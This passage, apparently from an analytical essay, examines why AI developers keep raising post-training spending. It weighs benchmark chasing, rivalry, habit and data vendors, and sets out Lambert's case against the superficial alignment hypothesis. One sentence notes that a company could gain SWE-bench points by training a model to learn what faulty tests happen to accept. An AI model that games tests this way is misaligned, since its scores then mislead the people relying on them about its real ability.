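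Developers may have kept scaling partly because cheap data makes the remaining expensive parts more valuable. A developer who pays an expert to build a task with a reliable grader may get tens of thousands of rollouts from it, instead of one answer for the model to imitate. At 20,000 rollouts, a $10,000 task costs 50 cents per attempt, excluding compute. That is much more than a synthetic comparison costs, but much less than an expert's written solution.

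### Benchmarks, rivals, habits and vendors

Developers may also spend money to raise their benchmark scores. They advertise these scores, and some train on material close to the tests, as NVIDIA did when it built prompts from IFEval's templates. Some SWE-bench tests are faulty, so a company could even gain points by learning what those tests happen to accept.

Customers' spending on coding suggests that they benefit from post-training, which would be unlikely if developers did it mainly to raise benchmark scores. 许 reports that SemiAnalysis's analysts attribute more than 70% of frontier companies' API revenue to coding and say that heavy business users spend as much as $100,000 per person a year. Customers may overpay for a fashionable product, but they also find out quickly whether the code works. Benchmark chasing probably has more effect on which skills developers train and how large the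 reported gains look than on whether they post-train at all.

Rivalry can raise spending even when extra training brings little benefit to the industry as a whole. A company that is one point behind on a benchmark may lose customers, so each has a reason to match the others. This explanation is hard to separate from the one that extra training improves capability, since rivals have most reason to copy a method that works. The strongest sign of wasteful rivalry would be a company raising its budget after its own experiments showed no gain. Outsiders can't see such experiments, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that doesn't compete for the same customers, also put Olmo 3 through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

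Habit is a weaker explanation for the continued scaling. If developers had kept copying InstructGPT, their methods would have stayed similar, but Meta replaced PPO with DPO, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without demonstrations, and several companies now train specialists and merge them. Lambert says the shape of post-training changed more in the past year than in the previous three. He also recalls in his book that in 2023 many companies doubted they needed RLHF and "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was a popular phrase, so the habit they had to overcome was closer to LIMA's advice.

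Data vendors' influence can't explain most of the growth in post-training spending, because compute costs far more than data and developers also produce a great deal of their own data. Microsoft built its own software tasks, and DeepSeek reduced its use of human annotation. Vendors' influence would be a more plausible explanation if developers who made their own data had stopped expanding post-training while those who bought it continued. Vendors do have an interest in convincing developers that they need more data, and they supply some of the public estimates of how much others are buying. 黄 notes that many data companies struggle to show, after delivery, whether their data made a model stronger, so developers may waste money on individual contracts.

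### Lambert's case against the hypothesis

Lambert thinks the spending reflects a change in what post-training does. A few thousand demonstrations can transform a model's answers and raise its scores on chat tests such as AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. But the gains don't always carry over to harder capabilities, and Lambert thinks this is why Meta wouldn't train its Llama chat models on LIMA's examples alone.

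Reasoning models provide the main counterexample. A base model trained with reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems can learn to write out long chains of reasoning, and then score higher on a range of other reasoning tests. A long chain of reasoning is in one sense a style, but writing one lets a model solve problems it would otherwise get wrong, so Lambert rejects the idea that style is superficial. Because of this and post-training's growing share of compute, Lambert would limit the elicitation view to lighter recipes, such as those that specialise an existing model for a particular use.

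Defenders of the superficial alignment hypothesis can reasonably reply that it is about where capabilities come from, and that a developer can spend a fortune searching for a change that takes few bits to describe, as the work on task complexity implies. Many of the measurements support them, including the pass@k results of Yue and colleagues and the token substitutions of Zhang and colleagues. Web text also shows people checking their work and starting again, so a base model may have learned those habits before reinforcement learning made them common.

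The reply is less convincing for long tasks, where small differences in accuracy at each step compound. A typical software task in Microsoft's chart takes 249 turns. If a model had to get every turn right, it would finish about one task in 350,000 at 95% accuracy per turn, and 29% of tasks at 99.5%. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so the actual gap is smaller. The two sides would also still disagree about whether finishing more tasks counts as a new capability.

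Developers have to pay for the same training whether it creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Which of these it does is still unsettled for the largest models, because most of the direct measurements come from small open models. Testing it would require giving a frontier base model many thousands of attempts at tasks that its post-trained version completes, and grading them in a way that doesn't give credit for lucky guesses.

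Lambert's point about compute is also weaker than the point about reasoning. Post-training's growing share of compute makes it more plausible that post-training teaches the model something new, but doesn't prove it. Some of that compute goes to longer rollouts, monitoring and repeated experiments, which don't necessarily change what the model learns.

### Expected returns and actual need

Spending is good evidence of what developers expect to be worthwhile. They have private test results, they know what their customers complain about, and they could use the same chips to serve users or train larger base models. When several companies with different methods all shift compute to the same use, their judgment deserves some weight.

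Developers keep spending because they judge that further post-training is worth the money, whereas the less-is-more thesis is largely about how much a small initial amount achieves. Suppose a thousand demonstrations bring an assistant 90% of the way to what its users want, and the remaining 10% costs $100 million. The developer would spend nearly all of its budget on that 10%. Its spending would look much the same if the thousand demonstrations had achieved nothing, so the total doesn't show how much they contributed.

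Developers can also be wrong. GPT-4.5 was a very expensive bet on pretraining, and Lambert calls it largely a failure as a consumer product because it was too big to serve to millions of people. Some of today's spending on environments may look like a similar mistake in a few years. Some of it also pays for knowledge that makes later training cheaper, just as R1's reinforcement learning allowed DeepSeek to post-train V3 for $10,000.

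To measure directly how much post-training a model needs, a developer would have to train one strong base model several times with, for example, 1%, 10% and 100% of its usual post-training. It would also have to choose the best recipe for each budget and compare the results on real users' requests as well as benchmarks. Tülu 3 did this for demonstrations, and Meta did it for Llama 2's safety data. Repeating it for a complete frontier recipe would be expensive, and the company that paid for it would have little reason to publish the results.
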